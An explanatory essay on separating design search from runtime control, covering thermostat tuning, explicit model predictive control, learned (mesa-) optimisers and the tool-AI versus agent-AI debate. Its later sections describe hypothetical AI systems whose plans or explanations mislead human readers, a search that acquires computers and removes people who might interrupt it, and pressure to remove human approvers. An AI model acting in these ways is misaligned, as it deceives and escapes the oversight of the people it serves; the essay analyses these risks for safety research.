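# Separating design search from runtime control as a safety mechanism

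## Searching for a design and running a controller

Separating design search from runtime control means making the difficult design choices before an automatic system goes into service. A search process tries many candidate designs, scores each one and keeps the best. A simpler mechanism, which does little or no searching of its own, then acts on the world. Control engineers work this way for reasons of cost and reliability. Some AI safety researchers also want the separation because, if a powerful optimiser only produces designs, people get a chance to check them before they are used.

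A home heating system can involve both a design search and a controller. Suppose an engineer writes a program that simulates a house through a 150-day winter. Every minute, the simulated controller subtracts the measured temperature from the temperature the occupants want, then multiplies the difference by a fixed number, called the gain, to set the opening of the hot-water valve. With a gain of 0.4 per degree, a room that is 1.5 degrees too cold gets a valve 60% open. Too low a gain leaves the room chilly, and too high a gain makes the valve swing back and forth. The program simulates the whole winter for each of 200 gains, about 43 million simulated minutes in total, and keeps the gain that scores best on fuel and discomfort. The engineer then writes that gain into a real thermostat, which does one subtraction and one multiplication a minute until spring.

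The program does design search, and the thermostat does runtime control. The scoring rule, fuel plus discomfort, is the specification. The thermostat's policy is the rule that turns a temperature into a valve opening, and it is frozen because its one parameter never changes after installation.

### Selection and control

Both the program and the thermostat "optimise" in the everyday sense. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) argued that the word covers two different things, selection (the program) and control (the thermostat). He was criticising a measure from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, which rates an optimiser by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. The measure is simple to apply to the program, where one winner out of 200 is about 7.6 bits, since 2 to the power 7.6 is roughly 200. It is harder to apply to the thermostat because the house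 has only one winter. Rating how well the thermostat steered it means imagining the winters that did not happen, and there is no agreed list of those. Yudkowsky's entry *Optimization*, as edited in 2026, still combines selection and control by defining an optimisation process as one that moves the world into improbable states by searching for plans.

Selection differs from control in four ways. First, the program can try a gain of 0.4, then 0.9, then go back to 0.4 and the same first of December, whereas the thermostat cannot rerun a cold night. *Control vs Selection* (2024) illustrates this with a heat-seeking missile, which has to fly to its target along one path, and a selector that could teleport to any point and back until it found the target. Second, the program gets a full score for every candidate, while the thermostat gets only a temperature reading, and the full result comes too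 late to act on. Third, testing 0.9 in simulation does not change how well 0.4 performs, but an hour of overheating warms the walls and floor and so changes what the valve should do next. Fourth, 199 bad simulated winters use only computing time, while the occupants have to live through the whole of the real one.

Demski described cases ranging from the inert to the agent-like. A bottle cap has no sensors or actuators. It holds water in because somebody chose a shape that does, and it keeps that shape. A thermostat has a sensor, an actuator and a rule for correcting the temperature. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, with no single part that represents its target. A guided missile may carry a simple model of where its target is going, but it probably steers by formula, without comparing alternative flight paths (he was not sure about real missiles).

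A chess program is a controller because it cannot take back a move in a real game, and each move changes the position it will face later. But it chooses each move by selection, generating many continuations, scoring them and discarding all but one. Demski described this as a control process implemented with a selection process inside it, and he thought it was the best known way to build very powerful controllers.

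The nesting matters because the inner search scores options in a model, but the controller has to work in the real world. In chess the model is exact because the rules fully define the game, but in heating it never is. *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues, 2019) lists what the usual one-equation model of a room leaves out, including sunshine, delays in the pipes, occupants' body heat and open windows. The same gap exists when the search comes first. The winning gain is the best of 200 for the model winter, and how well it works in the real house depends on how closely the model matches reality.

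Demski admitted that he had two clusters of examples, selection and control, but no formal definition to separate them. Quality of feedback does not separate them, because training a neural network on noisy scores is still selection, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Nor does whether earlier choices alter later ones. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines whose odds never change. No pull affects the next, but Demski counted the problem as control because every pull wins or loses real money. The best definition he found was the programmer's distinction between offline algorithms, where only the final answer matters, and online ones, where each output does. Evolution is a counterexample, because it is a textbook selection process that runs online, on living animals.

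He ended by wondering whether selection and control are better seen as two ways of analysing a system than as two kinds of system. This concession weakens the engineering idea less than it might seem to, because an engineer needs only the offline/online test to determine clearly whether a heating program can hurt anyone while it is still comparing gains.

### Base and inner optimisers

Demski was replying to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which uses "optimizer" more narrowly. The paper applies the term only to a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends only on internal structure, so it includes the program that compares gains and the chess program but excludes the thermostat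 and the bottle cap, however well they do their jobs.

Machine learning can involve two optimisers at once. The base optimiser is the process that searches for a trained model, normally gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error. If the resulting network itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective, it is an inner optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues named a "mesa-optimizer". The inner objective is whatever worked during training, not something a person specified, so it can differ from the intended one. In their toy example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may instead learn to head for red things.

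(Gradient descent is an odd fit for the word "selection", as a reader of Raymond Douglas's *Optimisation* (2026) objected, because it holds a single candidate and nudges it, with no pool of rivals. It still belongs with design search as long as none of the intermediate versions acts on anything outside training.)

When would a base optimiser produce an inner one? Hubinger and colleagues give a rough model. Take an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and a base optimiser with P bits of optimisation to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself at runtime, and spread the rest over the N situations. Each situation then receives

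(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not. Differentiating gives the break-even point: more runtime search pays for itself as long as one further bit of it costs the base optimiser fewer than N bits to build. Tic-tac-toe has so few situations that simple rules play it perfectly. Chess and Go have so many that the leading programs of the time had explicit search built into the player. The model is a toy and its inventors call it one, but it points to an awkward possibility. A design search over a varied enough task may favour a product that goes on searching after release, whether or not anybody asked for that.

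### Three arrangements

Search and control fit together in at least three ways, and building heating has examples of all of them.

In the first arrangement, the search finishes and a fixed controller takes over. The thermostat with its one gain is a small example, and collision-avoidance logic that engineers compute before an aircraft flies is a large one. The design stage can be simple. *A reduced-order model for dynamic simulation of district heating networks* (2022) describes a controller with two gains, one for the present error and one for the accumulated error, and sets both with an old tuning rule. Under this rule, an engineer raises the first gain until the output oscillates steadily, then puts that gain and the period of the oscillation into a formula. The resulting gains are 0.4748 and 0.0037, found with almost no comparison of candidates. The design stage can also be long, as when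 the fixed controller is a neural network that took millions of simulated steps to train.

A second arrangement repeats the search at every step of operation. Engineers call the standard version model predictive control. The controller uses a model of the building to plan the next day's heating, carries out only the first few minutes of the plan, then measures again and plans again. Buildings suit this because they change slowly. As Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) point out in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, there are several minutes to compute in between one adjustment and the next. (Solving each case afresh and applying a function learned from earlier solutions also go by the names direct and amortised optimisation, after Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*.)

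Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) compared these two arrangements in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, using one simulated house in Brussels with a heat pump. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward in simulation) and then froze them. A frozen network chose a heating level in 22 microseconds, while the predictive controller, which planned 24 hours ahead in 96 steps, took about 4 seconds, and 6.3 at worst. At the heaviest comfort weighting in their main comparison, the networks and the predictive controller were within about 2% of each other in energy use, but the predictive controller deviated from the comfort band by 6.5 kelvin-hours, compared with 13 to 14 for the networks. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour. The house's ordinary two-gain controller, which uses no forecasts, used more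 energy than any of these and deviated by 59 kelvin-hours.

The experiment does not show that the gap between 6.5 and 13 comes from giving up search at runtime. The predictive controller also had more information, including forecasts of the heat that the occupants would give off, and all the forecasts were exact. In the mildest of the three test periods, one family of frozen networks mostly did better than the predictive controller.

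A system can also combine the two arrangements. *What price to pay?* (2025) uses repeated simulation runs to search for a predictive controller's parameters before operation, and the controller then runs its own search throughout operation.

The remaining arrangement is a controller whose parameters change while it runs. Some early flight controllers adjusted their parameters in flight. For buildings, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe learning systems that sit above an existing control loop and keep adjusting its gains. This is attractive because a fixed gain suits one building in one condition, and a building's insulation, equipment and use all change.

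Fiducioso and colleagues built a system close to the heating example, except that the search happens during operation. Each morning, their algorithm chooses a pair of gains based on the outdoor temperature, then measures the day's results. They tested it in a simulator with measured weather from one winter in Zug, Switzerland, which allowed about 145 trials. Each trial stood for a day that somebody would have spent in the room, so, as in Demski's slot-machine problem, the results of every trial matter. The algorithm therefore picks only from gains that its statistical model predicts will keep overshoot, warm-up time and valve wear within limits. Over the season, costs were 32% lower than with the existing settings.

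Without a safeguard like this, letting a system learn while it is in use is hazardous. Demski explains that programmers hesitate to train a neural network inside a live website because training can make performance much worse for a while before improving it, and live code has to work acceptably from the start.

### The claims for freezing the design

The safety argument for searching first and then running a fixed controller comes down to four claims. None of them is true by definition.

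- People can inspect the design before use. A finished design holds still, so there can be a release gate, a check that it must pass between the search that produced it and its first real action. For a single gain this is easy. For a neural network, holding still is not the same as being readable. Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, worried about engineers who deploy a controller without realising that it does optimisation of its own, and wanted a definition that would let them find out from the code before running it. Reviewing his essay later, he wrote that to his knowledge nobody had developed one.
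- The computation at runtime has a known limit. The frozen networks of Liebeskind and colleagues do the same 72,704 multiplications at every step. The worst case for their predictive controller grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so they had to cut each attempt off after 2 seconds and accept the best plan found so far.
- The controller does no fresh optimisation in situations that its designers did not foresee. An inner optimiser can work out a new course of action on the spot, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, and if its objective is slightly wrong the new course may be a bad one. A fixed rule cannot do this. The price is that it cannot work out a good one either: Douglas warns that what selection produces tends to generalise poorly, and a thermostat below an open window in January will go on heating the street. The claim also assumes that there is no inner optimiser in the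 frozen design. Freezing a network's parameters does not remove a search procedure that those parameters encode.
- Operators can easily go back. If the new gain turns out badly, they reinstall the old one, whereas a controller that has adjusted itself every day since October has no single earlier version that anyone has tested against the house as it now is. But reinstalling the old gain only restores the controller. If the pipes froze in the meantime, they are still frozen.

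## Theory of what can be computed in advance

For one large family of controllers, engineers can move all the searching into the design stage without changing how the controller behaves. A model predictive controller normally solves a new optimisation problem at every step. Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) showed in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* how to solve that problem for every state before operation begins. Engineers call the result explicit model predictive control. At runtime, the controller only finds which of several regions contains the current state and evaluates that region's formula.

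The method needs a linear model, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action. The objective it minimizes must be a sum of squared terms, and any limits, such as a maximum valve opening, must also be linear.

### A controller small enough to solve by hand

Take a room that is x degrees warmer than its occupants want (x is negative if the room is too cold), and a unit that can heat or cool it by up to one degree in the next hour. If the unit changes the temperature by u, the error an hour from now is x + u. The cost to minimise is

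(x + u)² + u², with u between −1 and 1.

The first term is discomfort and the second is effort. An online planner would measure x every hour and search for the cheapest u. Algebra can do the same work once. The derivative of the cost with respect to u is 2(x + u) + 2u, which is zero at u = −x/2. The unit can deliver that as long as x lies between −2 and 2. Above 2, the cost is still falling when u reaches −1, so the best available action is full cooling, and below −2 it is full heating. The whole controller fits in a table:

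| Error x | Action u |
|---|---|
| below −2 | 1 |
| −2 to 2 | −x/2 |
| above 2 | −1 |

A room one degree too warm gets half a degree of cooling, which gives a penalty of 0.5, compared with 1 for doing nothing. A room three degrees too warm would ideally get 1.5 degrees of cooling but gets 1.

Bigger problems need the same steps, with more to keep track of. A limit is active when the best plan exactly meets it. For any fixed set of active limits, one linear formula in the state gives the best plan throughout a flat-sided region. *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations* (Bemporad, 2015) describes a program that finds one such region and its formula, then steps across each side into the neighbouring region, where normally one limit has become active or inactive. It repeats this until it finds no new regions. In the room example, it could start at x = 0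 with no active limits, cross x = 2 into full cooling and x = −2 into full heating, and then stop.

### What the table changes

Bemporad writes that the table and an online solver give "exactly the same" values for any state the table covers, so nobody watching the room could tell which was running. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, which means the solver counts as one and the table does not. They remark that a model that learns a separate output for every input can never be an inner optimiser.

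Computing the plan in advance therefore does not correct a bad specification, because the planner and the table make the same mistakes at the same moments. Suppose the real unit is four times as strong as the model assumes. When the room is one degree too warm, the planner and the table both call for half a degree of cooling, but the unit delivers two degrees and leaves the room one degree too cold. An hour later, the same error in the other direction makes the room one degree too warm again, and the swings continue for as long as the unit runs.

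Any gain in safety has to come from inspection and from bounded computation. The small table shows how strong inspection can be. When the error x is between −2 and 2, the next error is x/2, so the error halves every hour. Outside that range it shrinks by one degree an hour. The room therefore approaches its target from any starting temperature without overshooting. This two-line proof covers infinitely many states, which no number of test runs could do. But it applies only to the model, and a controller for the overpowered unit would pass the same inspection.

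Someone inspecting an online planner could derive the same formulas and reach the same proof, but would build the table in the process.

Bounded computation is the simpler benefit. Designers can calculate exactly how many operations the table will need in the worst case, whereas an online solver repeats its steps until it meets a stopping test. According to Bemporad, engineers typically tune the online version in simulation first and then generate the table for deployment. A release gate fits naturally between generating the table and deploying it. A new model or a new set of cost weights requires a new table, which needs its own inspection.

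The equivalence is also no longer guaranteed if the state falls outside the range that the table covers, or into a tiny gap left by rounding. Bemporad's method then picks the region whose boundaries the state violates least and extends that region's formula. Beyond the covered range, this no longer guarantees that the system stays within its limits. Engineers who are short of memory can also store only the regions that the controller visits most often in simulation, but this drops the formulas for rare states, where a designer might most want a guarantee.

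### How quickly the table grows

If the room's controller plans two hours ahead, with the same cost and limits in each hour, there are now five regions. Within 5/3 of a degree of the target, the first action is −3x/5 and the action stays within its limits in both hours. Between 5/3 and 3 degrees too warm, the unit cools at full power in the first hour and at less than full power in the second. Above 3 degrees too warm, it cools at full power in both. The cold side has two matching regions.

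Each hour adds two limits, so the one-hour problem has two and the two-hour problem has four. With q limits there are at most 2^q combinations of active ones, which is 4 for one hour and 16 for two. The real counts, 3 and 5, are smaller because many combinations never occur. For example, the unit cannot heat and cool at full power at the same time. Bemporad's electric-motor example has 18 limits, which allow 262,144 combinations, but it has only 215 regions. His program found them in about 5.3 seconds on a laptop.

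The number of regions still typically grows exponentially with the number of limits, and each extra planning step adds limits. In Bemporad's tests on random problems with six parameters, the average computing time rose from 0.013 seconds with 4 limits to 1.29 seconds with 20. *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates* (Mihai, Stoican and colleagues, 2025) still names the exponential growth in regions as the method's main challenge. Engineers mostly use the method for small problems, with one or two inputs, short plans and up to about ten state variables.

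The table's size is also hard to predict from the problem statement. In *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Zeilinger varied only the weight on effort in a problem with two state variables and one input, and the table had 11, 39 or 315 regions depending on that weight. An engineer who adjusts one number to get smoother behaviour may end up with a table many times longer to check.

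However, many of the regions are redundant because a controller carries out only the first action of each plan. In the two-hour room, the five regions share three first actions: −3x/5, full cooling and full heating. *Error-free approximation of explicit linear MPC through lattice piecewise affine expression* (2021) applies this to a larger system driven by a single force. Planning ten steps ahead produced 2,271 regions, but the part of the state space under study contained only 13 distinct formulas. The paper combines these formulas with nested minimums and maximums, just as the one-hour room controller can be written as max(−1, min(1, −x/2)). This reduced the number of stored values from 104,535 to 143, and the shorter version matched the optimal controller at all 5 million points tested.

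The same controller can be easy or hard to inspect depending on how it is written, because a person or a proof program can analyze 143 numbers much more easily than 104,535.

Some methods fall between storing the full table and searching entirely online. Jost and Mönnigmann, control engineers at Bochum, precompute only one region per limit. The controller uses these regions to identify active and inactive limits, so the online solver can drop those known to be inactive and treat those known to be active as equations. The solver still does some search at runtime.

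When a system evolves continuously rather than in fixed time steps, some boundaries between its regions are curved, which adds another difficulty. In *On Exact Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control Problems*, Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026) report that earlier work trained a classifier to tell the regions apart, which gave only an approximate map. They compute the curved boundaries exactly and demonstrate this on an industrial evaporator with seven regions and eight boundaries, four of them curved. With an approximate map, the controller may use the wrong formula near a boundary, so inspecting each formula is not enough.

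### When training favours runtime search

Engineers using explicit predictive control decide where the search will happen, but nobody makes that decision explicitly when gradient descent trains a neural network. The toy model by Hubinger and colleagues estimates how a base optimiser would split the work between itself and the network it produces.

The base optimiser can apply P bits of optimisation, where P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It uses f(x) bits to produce a network that does x bits of search at runtime (x no longer denotes a temperature). It divides the remaining P − f(x) bits among N situations that each need a separate policy, and uses them to tune those policies directly.

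If the base optimiser maximises the total in each situation, the amount of runtime search it selects is

x* = argmax [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], subject to f(x) ≤ P,

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the bracket largest.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. As an illustration, let P = 1000 and f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of runtime search is harder to build than the last. Setting the derivative to zero gives x* = N/2, up to a limit of about 31.6 bits, where building the search uses up the whole budget P.

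| Situations N | Runtime search x* | Direct tuning per situation | Total | Total without runtime search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 10 situations, search adds 2.5 bits to a policy that was already well tuned. With 50, search supplies about three-quarters of the total. With 100, the base optimiser does best by only building a searcher, without any tuning.

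These results depend heavily on the curve. With f(x) = x², a very small amount of search takes almost no bits, so some search helps even in a single situation. Real search procedures may need several working parts before they help at all. Suppose those parts take a fixed 500 bits, so that f(x) = 500 + x² for any search above zero. With 10 situations, the best searching network then gets 52.5 bits, compared with 100 from tuning alone. Search overtakes tuning only at about 45 situations, and at 50 it gets 22.4 bits, compared with 20 from tuning.

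Gradient descent faces a further obstacle, which Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. The formula assumes that the base optimiser can go straight to the best split, but gradient descent moves in small steps that each reduce error, so it may never build a search procedure that gives no benefit when half-built. It has more ways to reach the best split if the network has more capacity or an architecture suited to a wide range of computations.

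The assumption about N is even more problematic. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the count is vague, because an environment can look varied at one level of detail and uniform at another. In explicit predictive control, for example, the system with 2,271 regions and 13 formulas could be counted as having 2,271 situations or 13. Each region contains infinitely many states, all covered by one formula. Diversity therefore favours runtime search only if the situations share little structure that a designer or a training process can exploit beforehand. If every five situations could share one policy, the 50 situations in the table would count as 10, and the case for search would mostly disappear.

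The model also treats f(x) as independent of N, on the reasoning that a general search algorithm is much the same in every environment. This is plausible for chess and Go, where the same tree search works with different rules, but less so if each new environment requires its own predictive model, because the work of search then includes building that model.

Finally, the model assumes that every bit of runtime search is useful. If a network trained on mazes with red doors learned to search for red things instead of doors, its search would be fully useful in training but useless in a maze with blue doors. The base optimiser would still have selected that search, so the formula can predict that search will appear, but not that it will have the right objective.

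### Pressures for and against search

Hubinger and colleagues also draw qualitative predictions from the properties of the task and the training method.

A penalty on running time should discourage inner optimisers. If the trained network has to answer quickly, the base optimiser does better to work out useful rules in advance than to leave that calculation to the network. A penalty on description length, the amount of information needed to specify the policy, should have the opposite effect, because a search procedure is a compressed version of all the answers it would produce. For a single long maze, a list of every turn may take more space than a short program that finds a path through any maze. A base optimiser that favours short descriptions may therefore produce a general path-finder even though it trained on only one maze.

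Predictive control has the same trade-off. The 104,535-number table is long but needs only simple arithmetic at runtime. An online solver can be described more briefly, as a compact program plus the model and limits, but it does more computation at every step.

Machine learning applies both pressures together. A fixed number of layers limits the time a network has to compute an answer, while a limited number of parameters, and any penalty on large parameters, favour compact solutions. Knowing the direction of each pressure is not enough to predict which will have the greater effect.

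Memory weakens the time pressure because a network that can save intermediate results and return to them has more steps in which to finish a calculation. Recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, do this within a task. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory that persists across tasks to weaken the pressure further.

Narrow tasks should make inner optimisers less likely, because they keep N small. A collection of specialised systems might then cover a wide range of abilities without any of them needing general search. Tasks that involve predicting people may make inner optimisers more likely, because people plan, and a system that models planning could reuse that machinery for its own outputs. This makes it harder to judge whether a task is narrow from its output format. Predicting the next word has a simple output format, but it can involve predicting people because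 they wrote the text.

Programmers can also build the search themselves. In the leading chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues cite, programmers wrote the tree search and a network learned to guide it. Developing another search inside such a network would improve its performance less. The complete system still searches at runtime, so this approach does not separate design from control. However, engineers can find the search, limit its depth and record which options it considered.

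### The minimal-circuit conjecture

The prediction about time penalties led Hubinger and colleagues to tentatively conjecture that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem cannot be an inner optimiser. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of logic gates with no loops, so signals pass through it only once. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output.

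A circuit cannot repeat the same gates in a loop, so a circuit that compares 200 candidates needs gates to score each of them, and it then discards 199 of the results. It seems plausible that a smaller circuit could skip some of that work.

Some problems may have no such shortcut. A possible example is the optimisation task of finding the shortest route between two marked towns on a road map, where the map changes with each input. A circuit could avoid search by storing an answer for every possible map, but there are so many maps that the storage would need an enormous number of gates. A circuit that compares partial routes and discards the longer ones can be far smaller. If the smallest circuit works this way, it fits the definition of an inner optimiser and the conjecture is false.

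Explicit predictive control suggests that this is a real possibility. The number of regions in the table can grow exponentially with the number of limits, while the work needed to solve the same quadratic problem online with standard methods grows only polynomially. For a large enough problem, a circuit that carries out the solver's steps would be smaller than one that stores the table. This is not a disproof, because a circuit that does neither might be smaller still. The compression from 104,535 numbers to 143 is also a reason not to assume that the obvious table is the shortest one.

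One half of the conjecture may also be true and the other false. Hardware can test every region of a table at once and combine the results in a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the number of regions, so a table can be very large but shallow. Minimising depth may therefore favour precomputation where minimising size favours search.

Even a clear counterexample might not matter much for safety. The route-finding circuit looks for the shortest route, which is what its user asked for. The danger is a circuit that searches for something else, and a minimal circuit has no extra gates for an unrelated objective. But this argument applies only to the smallest circuit that gives the right answer for every input. Training checks a network only on a sample of inputs, and gradient descent does not look for the smallest network that fits them.

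### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge makes the same division in machine learning, between direct and amortised optimisation. The online planner is a direct optimiser because it solves each case from scratch. An amortised optimiser applies a function learned from solved cases, which spreads the computation used to find those solutions over all later uses.

For the room, direct optimisation finds the u that minimises the cost for today's temperature error. Amortised optimisation starts with a set of errors and their best actions, and chooses the parameters φ of a function f_φ so that its outputs are as close as possible to those actions on average. (This f is unrelated to the cost curve in the earlier model.) At runtime, the controller only evaluates f_φ on the new error.

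An explicit predictive controller can be seen as a limiting case of amortisation, in which the function reproduces every solution exactly over the range it covers. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) replaces the table of precomputed solutions with a deep neural network. Where the network only approximates the table, it can behave differently from the planner, and the difference depends on its training examples.

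If all the examples come from rooms between 2 and 10 degrees too warm, the correct action is always full cooling, so a learner could fit the data perfectly with the constant rule u = −1. In a room already at the right temperature, that rule would make the room one degree too cold, then two, then three. An online planner would do nothing at the target and start heating if the room became too cold.

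Millidge's safety claim concerns systems much more capable than a thermostat. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can find actions completely unlike anything it did before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. An amortised optimiser mostly extends the pattern of its training data. Its designers can shape the data as well as the objective, and extra computation goes into fitting the data more closely. If dangerous actions are very improbable in the data, a better fit should make the system safer. Millidge also expected amortised optimisers to show fewer sudden jumps in ability, and thought that designers could in theory characterise their behaviour in unfamiliar situations before deploying them.

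The weak point in the claim is that staying close to past behaviour is safe only where that behaviour was appropriate. In the cold-room example, the constant rule only repeated its training examples. Amortisation also copies any errors in those examples. If a direct optimiser produced the examples using the wrong model of the room, the learned function will make the same mistakes.

A more serious objection is that an amortised system may contain a direct one, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues describe in different words. For some problems, the best way to predict the solution is to solve the problem, so training may produce a network that has learned to search. Its designers could then overestimate its safety because they think of it as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs.

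Millidge raised this objection himself. He thought the neural networks of the time made powerful internal search difficult, because they processed each input through a fixed number of layers and had no natural way to branch or repeat. He was fairly uncertain, and expected that larger networks or new architectures could change this. The argument also applies only to a single pass. A language model that writes down intermediate steps and reads them back can carry a calculation across many passes, and Millidge described prompting a model to do this as drawing out a basic form of direct optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues' point about memory also applies here, because the text stores state and gives the system more time to search.

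Many practical systems combine the two methods. A learned function suggests promising actions or estimates how good a position is, and a planner uses this output to search more efficiently. Millidge thought advanced AI would most likely be a hybrid that relied mainly on amortisation. For such a system, the useful safety questions are how much the planner can search and how far it can depart from the learned function's suggestions.

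### Where the theory runs out

This kind of theory cannot show whether a particular trained network searches. Applying the P, N, x model requires f(x) for the training method and a count of the situations in the environment, and Hubinger and colleagues offer no procedure for finding either. Without those values, the model is compatible with a network full of learned rules, one that mainly searches, or any mixture of the two.

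Good test performance also does not show whether the network is a table or a planner, because the two can agree on every test case. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internal computations, as some have begun to do, or test it in situations that its training did not cover. In the room example, a single test at the target temperature would distinguish the planner from the learned rule that only cools.

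## Arguments about systems that only design

An engineer can check a small precomputed controller formula by formula before it moves anything. AI safety researchers have mostly argued about the harder case of an AI system far more capable than its users. They disagree about whether such a system would be safe if it only produced designs and plans and left people to act on them.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

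In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend the institute. The institute wanted to work out a goal that a superhuman AI could safely pursue on its own. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from launching such a system above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory behind it. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way.

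He preferred what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings and ask again, or ignore it. The heating equivalent is a program that compares 200 gains and prints the best one but isn't connected to a thermostat.

His argument has four premises:

1. A program that finds good actions works in separate steps. It scores the possible actions, and only then does something with the winner.
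2. Programmers can therefore replace the instruction to carry out the winner with an instruction to display it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives.
3. A program altered in this way is not using its display to achieve anything, so there is no reason to expect the display to deceive.
4. People who are not deceived can throw away a bad plan before it does any harm.

He concluded that a very capable AI would be far safer as a tool than as an agent, and still extremely useful.

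Karnofsky was not highly confident that intelligence always divides into scoring and acting, but he thought practically all existing software could run this way. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its top answers with their scores.

Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting the data and explain why. Programmers could then drop human review for particular kinds of request once experience showed that this was safe. If superhuman AI came from a program that improved itself, the programmers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and get a new tool. Anyone who launched an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore a theory of safe goals too, so Karnofsky thought the remedy was to stop such people.

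*Tools versus agents*, a response to his essay, describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, but a person reading the list would reject it.

### When explanations compete for a score

That plan is easy to reject because its description is short and honest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later in 2012 that people could not count on descriptions being short or honest.

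A tool for hard problems cannot score every possible plan. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. A tool that improves on human work needs clever shortcuts, and these affect which plan it ranks highest.

The tool then has to explain the plan. The full explanation of a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, its users may be unable to check that the resulting protein folds as claimed. Programmers who want understandable answers will therefore have to score the explanations too, and the search will select whichever explanation has the highest-scoring effect on the reader.

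Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide. The plan gets a perfect score because it eliminates the disease with no treatment cost.

This can happen even if the tool has no motive to deceive. Suppose it scores each plan out of 10 by how good the plan's description would look to a reader. Plans with accurate descriptions score at most 9, but one plan in 10,000 has a description that happens to mislead the reader into giving it 10. If the tool compares 100 plans, it has about a 1% chance of finding a misleading one. If it compares 100,000, it will almost always find one and recommend it, since the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 22,000. Having a person carry out the plan gives no protection, because the description has misled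 that person.

Karnofsky's tool, as he defined it, does not have this flaw. It scores routes by something like journey time, then summarises the calculation. This depends on a plain summary being possible. A route can be summarised plainly because a line on a map shows drivers nearly everything they need. A summary of a plan with thousands of steps has to leave things out, and a program that chooses well what to omit is probably comparing explanations.

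Experience with language models gives Yudkowsky some support. AI companies train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that raters of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 easily fell for answers that were fluent but wrong, or that needed research to check, though he gives no figures.

Yudkowsky's reply is much weaker where people can test a plan without relying on the AI's explanation of it. Branwen describes an AI that predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs, which doctors then test in the usual trials. A persuasive but false prediction would fail in those trials. Some mathematical answers are also hard to find but quick to check.

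The search could also cause harm before anyone reads its answer. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Branwen quotes, points out that a sophisticated search may need a plan for how to search. That plan could begin with getting more computers and removing anyone likely to interrupt. Bostrom thought it might then be better to build an agent openly, because programmers could more easily see which criteria would determine its output. However, a search plan can do this harm only if the program can carry it out. Cutting off network access and giving the program a fixed amount of computing power would remove the most obvious ways to do so, though the final answer could still influence its reader.

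In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons not to worry, and that the tool-agent distinction was a good candidate for such a reason. He changed his view after getting to know the field. His change of mind was about the experts and does not settle whether a tool would be safe.

### Would tools lose to agents?

Even if tools are safer, people may not stick with them. Branwen gives an economic reason for this and a technical one.

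The economic argument is that people want results, not just good plans for achieving them. On this view, a person who approves each action slows the system down and, once the system is good enough, makes its decisions worse. Whoever removes the approver would therefore gain an advantage, and competitors would follow.

The delay becomes a bigger disadvantage as the AI improves. Suppose a program takes 10 seconds to analyse a trade and a person takes another 10 to approve it. Making the program 100 times faster cuts the total from 20 seconds to 10.1, and approval takes up 99% of that. Removing the person would then make the whole process about 100 times faster.

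Branwen's evidence that approvers can make decisions worse comes from advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. The humans once helped a great deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but by around 2007, victories increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

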